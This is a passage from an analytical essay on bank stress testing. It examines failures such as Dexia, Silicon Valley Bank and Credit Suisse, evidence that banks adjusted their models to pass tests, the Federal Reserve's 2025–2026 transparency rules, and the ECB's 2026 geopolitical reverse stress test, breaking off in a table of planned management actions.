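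Patrick Honohan, the Central Bank of Ireland's governor, said the 2011 Irish test was designed in response to the market's scepticism about the banks. An outside firm, BlackRock, estimated the loan losses, and the stress scenario assumed that house prices would fall 58% from their peak. The central bank's *PCAR 2011 Review* (2012) compared the projections with events. By June 2012, halfway through the three-year scenario, house prices were 49% below their peak. Banks had recognised 112% of the loan losses projected in the base case and 63% of those in the stress case. Without the capital raised after the test, they would have been roughly halfway between the two projected positions.

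These figures are less exact than they look, because new accounting guidance made banks recognise losses early and the banks had sold fewer assets at a loss than planned. The stress case still exceeded what happened, as it should. But by 2011 it was already widely known that Irish property was the problem.

### Dexia in 2011

The European Banking Authority, which replaced CEBS in 2011, ran a tougher exercise that year, with a pass mark of 5% on a stricter measure of capital. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, did well. Its capital ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4% in the adverse scenario, and only eight of the 90 banks finished higher, according to FIRSTonline. The authority published the results in mid-July. On 10 October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg decided to break up the bank and guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

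Dexia held €21 billion of bonds issued by Greece, Italy and other weak eurozone governments. Better Markets' *Dexia brought to a halt* (2011) quotes a Financial Times account of how these holdings frightened the bank's day-to-day lenders. The stress test scenario reduced the value of government bonds that banks held for trading and required provisions against those they meant to keep. But the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) explains that the scenario followed the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. The same report warned that a worse government debt crisis could cut off banks' funding, the danger that brought Dexia down, but the authority left this out of its calculation because of political commitments.

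Dexia also had a weakness that a standard scenario could easily have missed. It had used swaps, contracts that exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, to protect itself against rising rates. If rates fell, it had to hand over cash as security. A witness told the French Assemblée nationale years later that this security had reached €32 billion, which the bank had to borrow. The 2010 European scenario raised interest rates throughout the EU, a change that would have brought in cash from Dexia's swaps.

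The European Commission defended the 2011 test by saying that government debt markets had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a weak defence, because a stress test is meant to show how banks would fare if conditions worsened. Andrea Enria, the chairman of the European Banking Authority, was franker. He acknowledged that the exercise had failed to reassure markets, especially because of its treatment of government debt, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*.

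Bankia, a Spanish property lender that had also passed, asked for €19 billion in May 2012 and revised its 2011 accounts, which had originally shown a profit of €309 million, according to FIRSTonline. This failure was different because changing the scenario does not correct a balance sheet that overstates what the loans are worth. The European Banking Authority had relied on national supervisors and the banks themselves to judge asset quality.

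### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 with a reported capital ratio of about 12%. Calling this a failure of stress testing, as people often do, conflates whether anyone tested the bank, whether the scenarios contained the event that hurt it, and whether a capital test can catch a run at all.

The Federal Reserve had not stress-tested Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion of assets faced the supervisory test only every other year, and those that had just grown past the threshold had time to prepare. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, but its first test was not due until 2024. Supervisors should probably test a bank sooner when it grows that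 fast. Europe has had a similar problem. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 exercise had left out some risky banks.

If the Federal Reserve had tested the bank, it would have used the wrong scenario. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In the severely adverse scenarios of 2021, 2022 and 2023, short-term rates stayed near zero or fell towards it. The 2023 exercise also included an experimental market shock with higher rates, but that shock applied only to the trading books of the very largest banks.

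A rough reverse stress test of the bank needs only a short calculation. At the end of 2022 it had about $91 billion of bonds that it intended to hold to maturity. Their average duration was about six years, so they would lose roughly 6% of their value for each percentage point that rates rose. A three-point rise would therefore cost about $16 billion, which was all of the bank's equity. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate by more than four points during 2022.

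Even the right scenario might have revealed little because of accounting rules. Banks may record bonds they intend to hold to maturity at cost, regardless of market value, and a bank of this size could also exclude losses on most of its other bonds from its regulatory capital. A capital test that followed these rules would have shown a healthy ratio while the bonds lost about $15 billion. To reveal the loss, the tester would have had to examine what would happen if the bank needed to sell the bonds.

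About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit for government insurance. After the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales, customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. No realistic amount of capital would have covered those withdrawals, but more capital could have helped prevent them, because depositors ran when they began to doubt the bank's solvency. A stress test that assumed rising interest rates and valued bonds at market prices might have forced the bank to raise capital in 2021 or early 2022, before customers had reason to leave.

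The bank had a warning from its own liquidity tests, which it repeatedly failed in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. When its models showed too much exposure to interest rates, the bank changed an assumption about how long deposits would stay, which made the exposure look smaller.

Credit Suisse failed with even better published figures, including a capital ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022. In its 2022 review of financial stability, the Swiss National Bank had judged the country's two largest banks well placed to absorb severe losses. Credit Suisse's American business had passed the Federal Reserve's stress test that June. But years of scandals and losses had worn down customers' trust, and they withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last quarter of 2022 alone. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged the bank's sale to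 UBS for 3 billion francs.

This case almost exactly fits the Financial Services Authority's definition of failure as a loss of confidence. No recession caused it, and a more severe recession in the scenario would not have revealed it. A reverse stress test that began with customers leaving would at least have covered the right event.

### How close were the projections?

Collapses are rare, so comparing projections with what later happened to economies and banks provides useful further evidence. An annex to the 2010 European results compares the scenarios used in the 2009 test with what happened that year. In five of the nine countries listed, GDP fell by more than in the benchmark forecast. Sweden's economy shrank by 5.1%, more than the 4.7% in its adverse scenario, and Spanish unemployment also exceeded the adverse figure. CEBS had reported the 2009 test's results in September of that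 year, when most of the year was already over.

Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, compared simple stress tests with many past banking crises. The great majority of scenarios based on a country's own history were milder than what followed, unless the economy was already weak. The relationships in the models also tended to break down. In a typical test, the economy shrinks and banks then lose money, but many banking crises began while output was still growing.

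Even with a severe scenario, a stress test can underestimate losses if it bases its estimates on the wrong kind of asset, as Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) showed in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*. They tested bonds backed by packages of loans, starting in February 2007, and treated them as company bonds with the same credit rating, a common practice at the time. Their scenario combined the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, with a price fall three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. For every rating except the top one, the bonds' actual losses were much worse than the test projected.

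UBS had partly hedged its largest mortgage positions, and its models treated the hedged positions as carrying no risk. Borio and colleagues point out that even a stress test using the actual events of 2007–2008 would have shown no loss on those positions.

Researchers have also compared supervisors' results with measures taken from share prices. Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, estimated how much each bank's shares would lose in a severe market fall, and how much capital the bank would then lack. The shortfall is

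k × (debts + value of the shares after the fall) − value of the shares after the fall,

where k is the required share of capital, such as 8%. If a bank has debts of 95 and its shares would be worth 2 after a crash, it needs 0.08 × 97 = 7.8 and is short by 5.8.

They found that the losses supervisors projected agreed fairly well with the market-based estimates, and that both were related to the losses banks later suffered. The two methods disagreed about how much capital banks needed. Supervisors asked for much less because they measured capital against risk-weighted assets. Suppose the bank in the example owns mainly government bonds, which carry little or no risk weight, so its assets of 97 count as only 20. Its capital of 2 then gives a ratio of 10%, and it passes comfortably. This is why a bank that held a lot of eurozone government debt could look strong in 2011.

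Share prices have the same weakness as value at risk. Borio and colleagues show that market measures of risk were unusually low just before the crisis. Supervisors could have used market data to correct their assessments in 2011, but it would have helped them little in 2006.

### Poor at warning, better in a crisis

Borio and colleagues conclude that stress tests of whole banking systems give poor early warning. They knew of no such test before the crisis that identified the build-up of risk. On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient", but the country's three main banks collapsed within two months.

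Their technical argument is that an ordinary shock can bring down an unstable financial system, but models that mostly leave out forced selling and withdrawn funding show serious damage only when the shock is enormous. Testers using these models therefore cannot produce serious damage with a scenario that people would believe.

A stress test run late in a boom starts from the banks' strongest figures, and the people who must act on it are at their most confident. Before 2007, banks usually paid 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more than expected central bank rates to borrow from one another. Borio and colleagues ask who would have taken seriously a scenario in which that gap rose above 3 percentage points, as it did in 2008.

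In a crisis these difficulties shrink. Supervisors know which loans are going bad, the starting figures are already poor, and bankers have less power to object. Supervisors then only have to work out how much capital each bank needs and which banks are beyond saving. Public money has to be available to fill the shortfalls, because otherwise the authorities have an obvious reason to find only shortfalls they can afford. Ireland's two tests fit this account well. The European exercise of 2010 aimed to reassure and had no common fund to recapitalise banks, while the Irish exercise of 2011 came with a rescue programme that could pay for the capital the banks needed.

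The argument is less convincing when applied to every test run in good times. Anyone could have found Silicon Valley Bank's problem a year ahead, without a model of panic, by calculating how much value its bonds would lose if interest rates rose. Borio and colleagues themselves suggest making scenarios harsher when credit and property prices have grown unusually fast compared with their long-run trends. The Federal Reserve's rules for setting unemployment and house prices in its scenarios do something similar, though they respond more to the state of the economy than to the growth of debt.

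### What the tests may have prevented

The strongest evidence for stress tests is still the confidence that returned after the American test of 2009. Frame and colleagues consider the Treasury's offer of capital critical to that test's credibility. Of the ten firms with shortfalls, only GMAC, a lender to car buyers, needed Treasury capital to fill its gap.

Tests have also led banks to raise capital in advance. Based on balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have failed the 2011 European test, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. But the European Banking Authority let banks count capital raised by the end of April 2011, and the roughly €50 billion that banks raised from January to April cut the number of failures to eight and the shortfall to €2.5 billion. In the United States, the largest banks roughly doubled their ratios of common equity to risk-weighted assets in the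 decade after 2009. International capital rules also became tougher in those years, so the tests account for only part of either increase.

The pandemic was the first severe shock to the system since these reforms. The Federal Reserve's 2020 scenario, published in February, had unemployment peaking at 10%. By April the actual rate was nearly 15%. In June the Federal Reserve ran three harsher versions, in which the large banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12% to between 9.5% and 7.7%. The actual ratio was higher at the end of the year than at the start. No large American bank failed, and banks kept lending.

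Banks entered 2020 with far more capital than in 2007, which surely reassured their lenders and depositors. But Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package in March, which kept many households and firms paying their debts, and the Federal Reserve supported bond markets and restricted banks' dividends and share buybacks. The losses in the June scenarios did not occur, so the year did not test whether the banks could have absorbed them. It is better evidence that the combination of strong banks and large public support works than that the stress tests had measured the banks' strength correctly.

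A list of bank failures understates how well stress tests work because it omits the failures they prevented. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, five will fail unless they raise capital. A test identifies four of the five, which raise capital and survive. The fifth passes the test and later fails. An observer who studies only failures will find that every failed bank had passed, although the test caught 80% of the banks in danger. The four survivors may even look like false alarms.

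Supervisors test the largest banks, which differ from the rest in many other ways, so comparing tested banks with untested ones doesn't solve the problem. Governments were also already rescuing some of the banks that raised capital before the 2011 European test. Judging the tests fairly would require banks that went through a severe shock without new capital or public help, which governments have good reasons to prevent.

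## What happens when banks know the test in advance or gain by passing it?

A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA began holding seminars with banks about stress testing. At the first, officials learned that the stresses the banks routinely used were very modest, and asked why. Haldane, who was there, expected to hear about disaster myopia or the difficulty of modelling spillovers between banks. One banker gave a simpler explanation that left the others staring at their shoes: nobody gained by running a severe test and showing it to management. If the shock came, the staff would very likely lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

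Later the Bank and the FSA asked banks to run a scenario much like the crisis then under way. Some replied that it would take months, because they did this kind of exercise only once a year, for the regulator. A test that takes months can hardly guide decisions about risk. Haldane concluded that banks were using stress tests to manage their regulators, which he called "regulatory camouflage".

A compulsory test with capital at stake prevents banks from avoiding severe scenarios, but it also gives them a reason to want a good result. They can get one by becoming safer, but also by buying assets that do well in the supervisor's scenario, choosing models that predict smaller losses, or learning from past tests what the next one will contain.

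### Buying what does well in the scenario

Interest rates fall in recent American scenarios, which favours banks that own bonds. Suppose the example bank, with risk-weighted assets of 500, adds 50 of government bonds with a duration of six years, and the rules count changes in their value as capital. If the yield on these bonds falls by one percentage point in the scenario, the bank gains about 3, which adds 0.6 points to its capital ratio under stress. If yields rise by three points instead, it loses about 9, which takes 1.8 points off the ratio. The purchase improves the bank's test result but exposes it to losses from rising interest rates, the danger that ruined Silicon Valley Bank.

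Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, warn that a routine test may lead banks to optimise for one particular hurdle and create risks that are harder to detect, but they did not measure whether banks had done so. The closest evidence comes from a German rule that let banks use their own models to set capital requirements. Loans made under this rule had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often, according to work by Behn and others that Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) summarise in *Modeling Your Stress Away*. The large banks that benefited also expanded their lending at the expense of smaller ones. This shows that a capital rule can change who lends and how much, but it doesn't establish that stress tests have moved banks into particular assets.

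### Choosing the model

There is more direct evidence that banks adjust their models. The European Banking Authority publishes the loss rates each bank projects in its stress test, by country and type of loan. Niepmann and Stebunovs, two economists at the Federal Reserve, used these figures to estimate how strongly each bank's projected losses responded to GDP growth, unemployment and inflation. This gave them approximate copies of each bank's 2014 and 2016 models. They could then run the 2016 scenario through each bank's 2014 model to estimate what the bank would have reported if it had not changed its model.

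For example, a bank's 2014 figures might imply that its loss rate rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point of unemployment. If unemployment is two points higher in the 2016 scenario, the old model predicts a loss rate one point higher. If the bank reports no increase on a similar set of loans, the difference must come from a change in the model.

Across 50 observations, model changes reduced losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario. Without the model changes, losses in the adverse scenario would have been higher by an average of 1.7% of a bank's CET1 capital, or 0.2 percentage points for a bank with a capital ratio of 12%. For the ten banks that gained most, the average was 15% of capital, or 1.8 points on the same ratio.

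Banks also change their models to improve them, and some of the evidence fits that explanation. The models predicted actual loan losses about as well in 2016 as in 2014, or slightly better, and banks whose 2014 models had been too optimistic tended to make them more pessimistic. Estimation error could also explain part of the pattern. If the researchers overestimated how sensitive a bank's 2014 model was to unemployment, they would overestimate both the extra losses it should have reported and how much of those losses it avoided reporting.

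Investors' reaction is harder to explain innocently. In the two days after the 2016 results, the shares of banks with larger model-driven reductions did better than others, but the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default rose. That cost should have fallen if investors had thought the loans were safer. They seem to have expected lower capital requirements, which would allow larger dividends and leave less protection for lenders.

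Other research is more favorable to the European tests. Philippon and others, whose method Niepmann and Stebunovs borrowed, found the 2011 and 2014 tests informative, with no bias by bank size or type of ownership. They did not study the 2016 test, so their results do not contradict the later finding. A more recent paper, *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, argues in its title that supervisors' questioning restrains banks. Niepmann and Stebunovs found a hint of this effect, as models improved more at banks with little spare capital, which supervisors may have examined more closely.

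A supervisor that uses its own models, as the Federal Reserve does, may also have motives of its own. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2015 study by Bird and others, who found that the Federal Reserve appeared to bias its published capital ratios upwards for large banks and downwards for poorly capitalised ones. Banks whose ratios were biased upwards were then less likely to strengthen their capital.

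### When the results stop changing

If a test barely changes from year to year, banks can work out what it rewards even when the models are secret. Glasserman and Tangirala compared the losses the Federal Reserve projected for 18 large banks in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Across banks and loan types, the correlation between projected dollar losses was 0.96 for 2012 and 2013, and 0.99 for 2013 and 2014.

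Those figures exaggerate the point, because a bank with a large mortgage business will have large projected mortgage losses every year. Loss rates (losses as a share of loans) are a fairer comparison. Their correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.74, or from 0.84 to 0.90 without one outlier for Goldman Sachs. It also rose for each type of loan. Three tests are a short record, but the results were becoming easier to predict.

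More surprisingly, two scenarios within the 2014 test produced almost the same pattern of losses. Each scenario consisted of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could easily have hurt different types of loan. Yet for a typical bank, a straight-line fit to its losses by loan type in the milder scenario explained 96% of the variation in its losses in the harsher one. Bank of America's losses were a little over 25% higher in the harsher scenario across all its types of loan. The harsher scenario effectively scaled up the losses from the milder one, so it revealed almost nothing new about where a bank was weak. Glasserman and Tangirala suspect that the testing process produced this pattern, since real loans would respond to different shocks in more complicated ways.

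They also found no significant link between a bank's projected losses in 2014 and how its share price moved the next day, which suggests that investors learned little from the loss figures. However, the Federal Reserve announced other decisions at the same time, including that Citigroup had failed the test because of weaknesses in its internal processes. Flannery and others used a different method and found that announcements of American test results brought unusually large share price movements and heavy trading. Both findings can be right if investors cared more about the other decisions than about the losses.

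Some stability in test results is healthy, because a bank whose loans hardly change should perform similarly each year. Glasserman and Tangirala suggest using more scenarios, making them differ more from one another, and accounting for how banks' reactions affect other banks. These changes would make it harder for banks to prepare for one expected recession.

Banks have complained of the opposite problem, that their capital requirements change too much from year to year. Both complaints can be true because a requirement depends on the difference between losses and income. The example bank loses 25 and earns 10, so it uses up 15 of its capital and its capital ratio falls by 3 points. If projected losses rise by a tenth, to 27.5, the ratio falls by 3.5 points, which is a sixth more. Losses can therefore be fairly predictable while the requirement still changes enough to disrupt a bank's dividend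 plans.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise its stress test. The same month, industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed for more openness and a say in how it made the rules, as 鲍 recounts. According to Hintze (2026), the groups complained in the lawsuit that opaque models produced volatile results. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of the complaint. She regretted that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

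In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October, it put its models and the 2026 scenarios out for public comment. Under a further proposal, described in a Federal Reserve (2025) staff memo, it would publish its model documentation and scenarios every year and invite comments on the scenarios and any material model changes before using them. The final rules of 30 September 2026 largely follow these proposals.

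As of December 2026, the new rules are final but have not yet affected any bank's capital requirement because the buffers are still frozen. The averaging starts late so that it will use only models that have been through public comment. The Federal Reserve is also revising its model of banks' noninterest income, on which it requested comment when it approved the rules.

Three members of the Federal Reserve's board set out the main arguments for disclosure in October 2025, each in a *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Miran (2025) argued that disclosure would build trust, make requirements more predictable and improve the rules. Waller (2025) stressed fairness and outside feedback on the models. Bowman also complained that banks had no "meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

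In the example, the supervisor's model assumes that defaults rise by 0.8 points for each one-point rise in unemployment. If the right figure for the bank's borrowers is 0.6, its ratio should fall by 2.2 points instead of 3, and the error forces the bank to find extra capital of 4. The bank can't show that the model is wrong unless it can see the model.

Banks have a strong reason to point out errors in the Federal Reserve's stress test model that raise their capital requirements, but none to point out errors that lower them. Academics and campaigners could point out the latter, but they have less money at stake and know less about the loans. Even if every comment is correct, a model that the Federal Reserve revises mainly in response to banks is likely to become more lenient.

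Barr (2025), who cast the only vote against the proposals, predicted this kind of drift. He expected the models to become less cautious and banks to game the test, resulting in "illusory comfort" and weaker capital requirements. In a speech the month before, summarised in FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, he had compared publishing the models to handing out an exam in advance. He also feared that public comment would make the models slow to change. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is a precedent, since it was fully published and never updated. Barr (2026), *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, said the stagnation had already begun, because banks were keeping buffers based on old results while the Federal Reserve consulted.

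Publication could also make banks more alike. If a bank's capital requirement depends on the Federal Reserve's model, the bank has a reason to use that model for its own decisions. Glasserman and Tangirala note that banks already faced this incentive when the models were secret. Suppose the shared model underestimates losses on one type of commercial property loan. Those loans will require too little capital for their risk, and every bank will hold too many of them. When the loans go bad, the banks will also try to sell the same assets at the same time. If the banks had used different models, some would probably have avoided these loans.

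Publishing a scenario is less risky if the supervisor tests balance sheets from an earlier date, which banks can no longer change. The Federal Reserve published its proposed 2026 scenarios on 24 October 2025 but tested balance sheets as of 31 December, so a bank had more than two months to buy or sell assets. The staff memo proposed using an earlier balance-sheet date, 30 September, to allow time for public comments. If the scenarios still come out in October, banks would also be unable to adjust the tested balance sheets after seeing them. A bank could still prepare earlier by studying the models and the published guides to scenario design, which remain available between tests.

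Nobody yet has good evidence on how much damage disclosure will do. In June 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since 2020. That was the first test after the models went out for comment, but it provides little evidence about gaming because the buffers were frozen, so banks had less to gain from a good result. The first useful evidence will come when banks know the models and their buffers depend on the results. Given how predictable the losses already were in 2014, secrecy probably protected the test less than Barr's comparison with an exam implies.

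### A test with no pass mark

Barr would prefer to stop using the test result to set each bank's capital automatically, so that the Federal Reserve could keep its scenarios and models flexible and secret. He conceded that capital requirements would then reflect each bank's own business less closely, and proposed individual requirements to compensate, Banking Dive reports. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the industry's main lobby groups, objected that this would abandon the move towards openness. *Stress Tests and Policy* (Feldberg and Metrick, 2019) makes a similar case for tests in ordinary times, arguing that supervisors should use them to look for emerging risks and be cautious about forcing rapid changes in a bank's capital.

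Reverse stress tests seem to go further in this direction. A bank can't fail one and has no projected loss to make smaller. Because the FSA chose not to tie capital requirements directly to the results, a bank that admits it would fail in a funding freeze doesn't automatically have to raise capital.

But the European test of 2016 had no pass mark either, and banks still appear to have adjusted their models. They had an incentive to look good because supervisors used the results when deciding how much capital each bank needed, and investors knew this. A reverse test can create the same incentive, since the Prudential Regulation Authority may require a bank to deal with a weakness that the test has revealed. A bank that wants to avoid this could report that only a world war combined with a depression would make it fail. It could also overstate how well its management actions would work, so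 that more ordinary scenarios would not appear to cause failure.

A supervisor might penalise banks for concealing weaknesses. Suppose fixing a weakness would cost a bank £20 million, and the supervisor has a one-in-ten chance of discovering it if the bank says nothing. The penalty would have to be more than £200 million before the bank could expect to lose more by staying silent than by fixing the weakness. Even a penalty that large would only deter banks from hiding weaknesses they know about, and it would give managers a reason not to look for others.

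If nothing depends on the result, managers have less to hide, but they also have little reason to spend time on the search. The banker at Haldane's seminar described the same situation. Haldane supported reverse tests, but he also wanted stress test results to go to banks' risk committees and affect the banks' capital and funding plans. He wanted supervisors to ask executives how they would respond, and whether their defences would work if the whole system was under stress. He also saw a case for publishing each bank's results, which would bring back much of the pressure to look good.

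One compromise is for the supervisor to penalise a bank for searching carelessly or failing to fix what it finds, but not for finding a weakness. The FSA did some of this when it sent poor reverse tests back to firms. To do it well, a supervisor has to recognise a careless search without knowing what a careful one would have found. Comparing banks helps, since the supervisor can ask one bank why it left out a danger that nine similar banks named, but it doesn't help with a weakness that only one bank has.

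## Do reverse stress tests bring hidden assumptions to light?

In the example bank's forward test, a recession takes the capital ratio from 12% to 9%, and the managers conclude that the bank is safe. They are assuming at least four things: that unemployment will rise by no more than five points, that defaults will keep rising by 0.8 points for each point of unemployment, that the bank could sell loans or cut its dividend as planned if matters got worse, and that nothing outside the calculation will go wrong, such as lenders asking for their money back.

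A hidden assumption can concern the size of the shock, the links inside the model, the responses available in a crisis, or a factor that the model leaves out. Reverse stress tests reveal some of these better than others. It also matters who finds the assumption, because a bank can overlook one that is obvious to a supervisor with a hundred submissions to compare.

Supervisors have published little about what firms' reverse tests contained. The Financial Services Authority told firms in 2011 that it was interested even in scenarios they survived, if these uncovered "material issues", but its answers contain no test results. In 2009 the Basel Committee reported that some banks had successfully used reverse tests to identify concentrations of risk and other vulnerabilities, but it did not name the banks or describe any weakness that a test had found. The banks were also judging their own work,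 soon after the crisis had exposed many of the concentrations. The Committee did record a change of mind, adding that most senior managers had previously seen little value in analysing such remote events.

Much better evidence arrived on 31 July 2026, when the ECB published the results of a reverse stress test at 110 banks.

### What the ECB asked banks to do

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, had told European lawmakers about the exercise a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB Stress Test to Ask Banks Which Geopolitical Risks Would Hurt* (2025). The formal request followed in December 2025. Each bank had to identify the most relevant geopolitical events that could lower its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points. It then had to report how those events would affect its funding, which operational problems might accompany them, and how it would respond.

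Banks used their own models. To save them work, the ECB let the exercise replace the stress test they would otherwise have submitted with their annual assessments of capital needs.

The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) bases its target on past capital losses in the EU's national banking sectors. Among sectors that lost capital over the previous 15 to 20 years, a period that includes the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis, the median fall in a given year was around 225–250 basis points. The ECB set the target a little above that and called it "conservative but not excessively severe". About a fifth of the banks chose an even higher target.

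The ECB also barred banks from assuming any government support beyond what governments had already approved. In 2008 the FSA had suspected British banks of counting on a rescue if the whole market was in trouble. The ECB's rule removed that assumption without anyone having to discover it. Banks could still assume that central banks would change interest rates.

### How large a shock?

Before the crisis, banks used the word "severe" for scenarios that cost them no more than one quarter's earnings. No bank could do that here, because it had to keep making its scenario worse until it reached the target. A reverse test is most dependable against assumptions about severity, because the calculation determines the size of the shock.

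But the ECB still had to choose a severity when it set the 300 points, and it based that choice on the recent past. It used a median, so half of the episodes were worse. The recorded falls were also averages for whole banking sectors, which hide the banks that lost most. And they were falls in single years, while Ireland's banks took several years to reveal their losses. Some governments put capital into their banks during those crises. Unless the ECB removed that money from its figures, the recorded falls are smaller than the underlying losses, so the target may include some of the public support that banks were forbidden to assume.

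A fall of three percentage points isn't failure either. The example bank reaches the target when unemployment rises by five points, but its ratio falls to the American minimum of 4.5% only when unemployment rises by 12. The search would miss a threat that appears only between the two, much as Breuer and colleagues missed the strong franc when they limited their search to four standard deviations. In its 2025 results, the EU's ordinary forward test took 3.7 percentage points off banks' combined ratio, which is more than the ECB asked for here. The ECB warns against comparing the two, because the forward test holds balance sheets constant and applies other cautious rules. Even so, most banks were looking for a severe crisis that they would survive.

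### What the size of the shock reveals about the model

A reverse stress test calculates how severe a scenario must be, which helps show how much the answer depends on the bank's model. The example bank's test gives a five-point rise in unemployment because its model adds 0.8 points of defaults for each point of unemployment. With a model that adds only 0.4 points, the test would give a ten-point rise.

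A bank whose model is insensitive to unemployment would look strong in a forward test, but in a reverse test it has to report that unemployment would need to rise ten points before it lost three points of capital, and readers will want to know why.

In 2026, the ECB compared each bank's shocks to output, unemployment, inflation and property prices with their historical range in the bank's home country, and found large differences in severity. If a bank needs a shock beyond what is statistically plausible, the ECB says it may have little risk, or its models may respond too weakly to adverse shocks. The size of the shock doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone has to compare the model with the bank's losses in past recessions or with similar banks. The ECB doesn't say how many banks each explanation applies to.

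Some banks linked their scenarios to results in plainly odd ways. In a few submissions, loan losses fell during the crisis, and in others a bank's income or credit losses responded far too strongly or hardly at all. Sometimes the simulated losses were not clearly connected to the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble. Requiring banks to connect a narrative to figures, and then reading both, allowed supervisors to find these faults.

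It is less clear how often the banks noticed such faults themselves. A reverse test normally runs on the bank's existing models. The Financial Services Authority had reassured firms about this, noting that several of those it surveyed expected no extra computing costs. Reusing the models made the requirement cheap, but it also means that a wrong link in the ordinary stress test will be in the reverse test too. The result will surprise the bank only if the link is so wrong that the required scenario looks absurd. In the example, a model that uses 0.8 where the true value is 1.6 gives a required scenario of a five-point rise in unemployment, which looks reasonable.

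### Different banks, different dangers

Letting banks write their own scenarios produced more variety than a common scenario could have. The triggers included wars, interrupted supplies of energy and other goods, sanctions, political instability, cyberattacks and a general loss of economic confidence. Some banks imagined an ordinary recession and others stagflation, in which output falls while prices rise quickly. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others.

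Which banks are hurt depends on whether interest rates rise or fall. Dexia had to hand over cash when rates fell, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's bonds lost value when rates rose. A supervisor with one scenario has to pick a direction, and will miss one of these two banks. In the ECB's exercise, a bank that earns less when rates fall could report this, and banks commonly reached the target through lower interest income as well as loan losses. The damage to borrowers also varied by scenario. Wars particularly harmed farming, hotels and restaurants, while cyberattacks strongly affected manufacturing and transport.

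The ECB takes this variety as a sign that the exercise was useful. That is probably right for banks whose scenario matched their business, but variety alone is weak evidence, because a hundred banks choosing at random would also produce it. The ECB itself complained that some scenarios were unconnected to the bank's most vulnerable loans, so some choices were poor.

### Capital fell and the depositors stayed

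The exercise worked least well on the link between a bank's capital and its funding. Supervisors measure a bank's cash position partly by the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides its liquid assets by the net cash it would expect to pay out over 30 days of stress. The minimum is 100%. The median ratio fell from 186% at the start of the banks' scenarios to 163% after a year of crisis. If expected payments stay the same, a bank whose ratio falls by that much has used only about an eighth of its liquid assets.

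The ECB found that several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity, even though the test had them losing at least three percentage points of capital during a war or a trade crisis. Customers pulled their money out of Credit Suisse in 2022 without any such fall in its published capital ratio. The ECB also found that many banks' tests captured the connection between losses and funding poorly. A number of banks showed little or no change in their foreign-currency position, although dollar lenders may be among the first to leave a European bank in a geopolitical crisis. At some banks, the foreign-currency ratio did fall below 100%.

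Northern Rock failed because it assumed its lenders would keep funding it, yet many banks made a similar assumption in the ECB's 2026 reverse stress test. Part of the reason is that the ECB defined the outcome as a loss of capital and asked about liquidity only as a consequence. A bank could complete the test by describing bad loans that lowered its capital ratio by 300 basis points and reporting a slightly lower cash position. Under the FSA's definition of failure, the bank would have had to start with its lenders leaving and work out why.

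People running a reverse stress test look for causes of a chosen outcome and pay much less attention to anything that doesn't contribute to it. It was the supervisor who noticed the assumption about funding, having asked for liquidity figures and seen that they hardly moved.

The ECB also thought some banks were too optimistic about expanding their balance sheets in a downturn, since growth supports the income that a crisis would threaten. In a reverse test with a fixed target ratio, growth can also reduce the loss needed to reach the target. Suppose the example bank assumes that its risk-weighted assets grow from 500 to 550. A ratio of 9% now corresponds to capital of 49.5, so the bank needs to lose only 10.5 of its original 60, instead of 15. The extra lending has cut the required loss by 30%. The ECB doesn't say that any bank did this deliberately, but a supervisor who saw only that the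 ratio had fallen by 300 basis points would not notice that growth had caused part of the fall.

### The same way out for everybody

The clearest discovery concerned management actions, the steps banks said they would take if their scenario came true. Where banks estimated the effects, these actions recovered a material share of the lost capital. The ECB judged most of the plans reasonable in isolation, and then counted them.

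| Planned action | Share of the 110 banks | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend dividends or cut other distributions | 59% | Shareholders and other investors, who may take it as a sign of trouble |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | Nobody's, but borrowers must find credit elsewhere |
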